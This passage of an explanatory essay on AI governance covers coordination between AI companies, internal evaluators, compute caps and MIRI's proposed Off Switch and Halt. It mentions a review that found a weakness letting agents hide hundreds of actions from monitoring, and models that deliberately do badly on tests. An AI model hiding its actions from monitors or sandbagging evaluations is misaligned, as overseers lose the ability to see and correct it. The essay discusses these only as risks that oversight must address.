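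Caution and profit will probably conflict, however, when a model seems well behaved but is too capable to be safe. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to stop at a safe level. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both stop and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2. Now suppose a company that continues alone expects accidents of its own to reduce its benefit to 2.5. Each company then does better by stopping if the other stops. Both would still continue if they didn't trust each other, but they could solve this by proving that they had stopped. In the first case, they would need penalties as well as proof.

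Some company leaders now talk as if they were in the second case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

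Inside evaluators could help companies trust each other, and they may find things that the developers miss. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they reported their findings in October. An evaluator who can find a problem but can't stop a training run still depends on the company to act. Neither Amodei's commitment nor Altman's sets a capability level that his company won't exceed.

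### Ceilings that somebody enforces

Aguirre would respond to competition by limiting computing power by law, as part of his rules against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Computing power is much easier to measure than danger. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second for 100 days, the total is about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. An inspector can work this out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without understanding the model or trusting its test answers. A cap would therefore apply even to a model that deliberately did badly on tests.

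A cap on training becomes less protective over time because the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year as methods improve. After three years, a cap that was safe when governments set it would allow a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or set it well below the dangerous level at the start. The cap also doesn't stop people from giving a permitted model better tools, which made a large difference in the example of the ten-step attack. And it applies regardless of what a model can do, so a harmless biology model could exceed it while a smaller but more dangerous model stayed under it.

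MIRI's team prefers to start with an Off Switch, its name for the technical equipment, laws and institutions that governments would need to monitor AI development and restrict it when they choose. The team expects governments will eventually have to use it for a Halt, a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue. That could take decades. The team admits that a Halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy.

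A large advantage of an Off Switch is that governments could start building it without agreeing on where the danger threshold is, or even on whether misaligned AI is a serious danger, since the same controls would help against terrorists. But somebody would have to decide when to use the switch, with the same unreliable tests that companies have now. If governments waited for clear proof of danger, the system that provided it might already be too capable to stop.

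The team also considers a world in which countries keep each other's AI at a safe level by threatening sabotage. A government that saw a rival approaching a dangerous system might attack the rival's data centre or corrupt its training, and the fear of this could slow everyone down. This works only if each country can see what the others are building and could sabotage it. The team thinks both are probably true for now, while the most advanced training still needs many thousands of specialised chips. It leaves open whether security at AI projects will be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies. If developers learned to build equally capable systems with far fewer chips, spying and sabotage would become harder, and so would enforcing an Off Switch or a cap.
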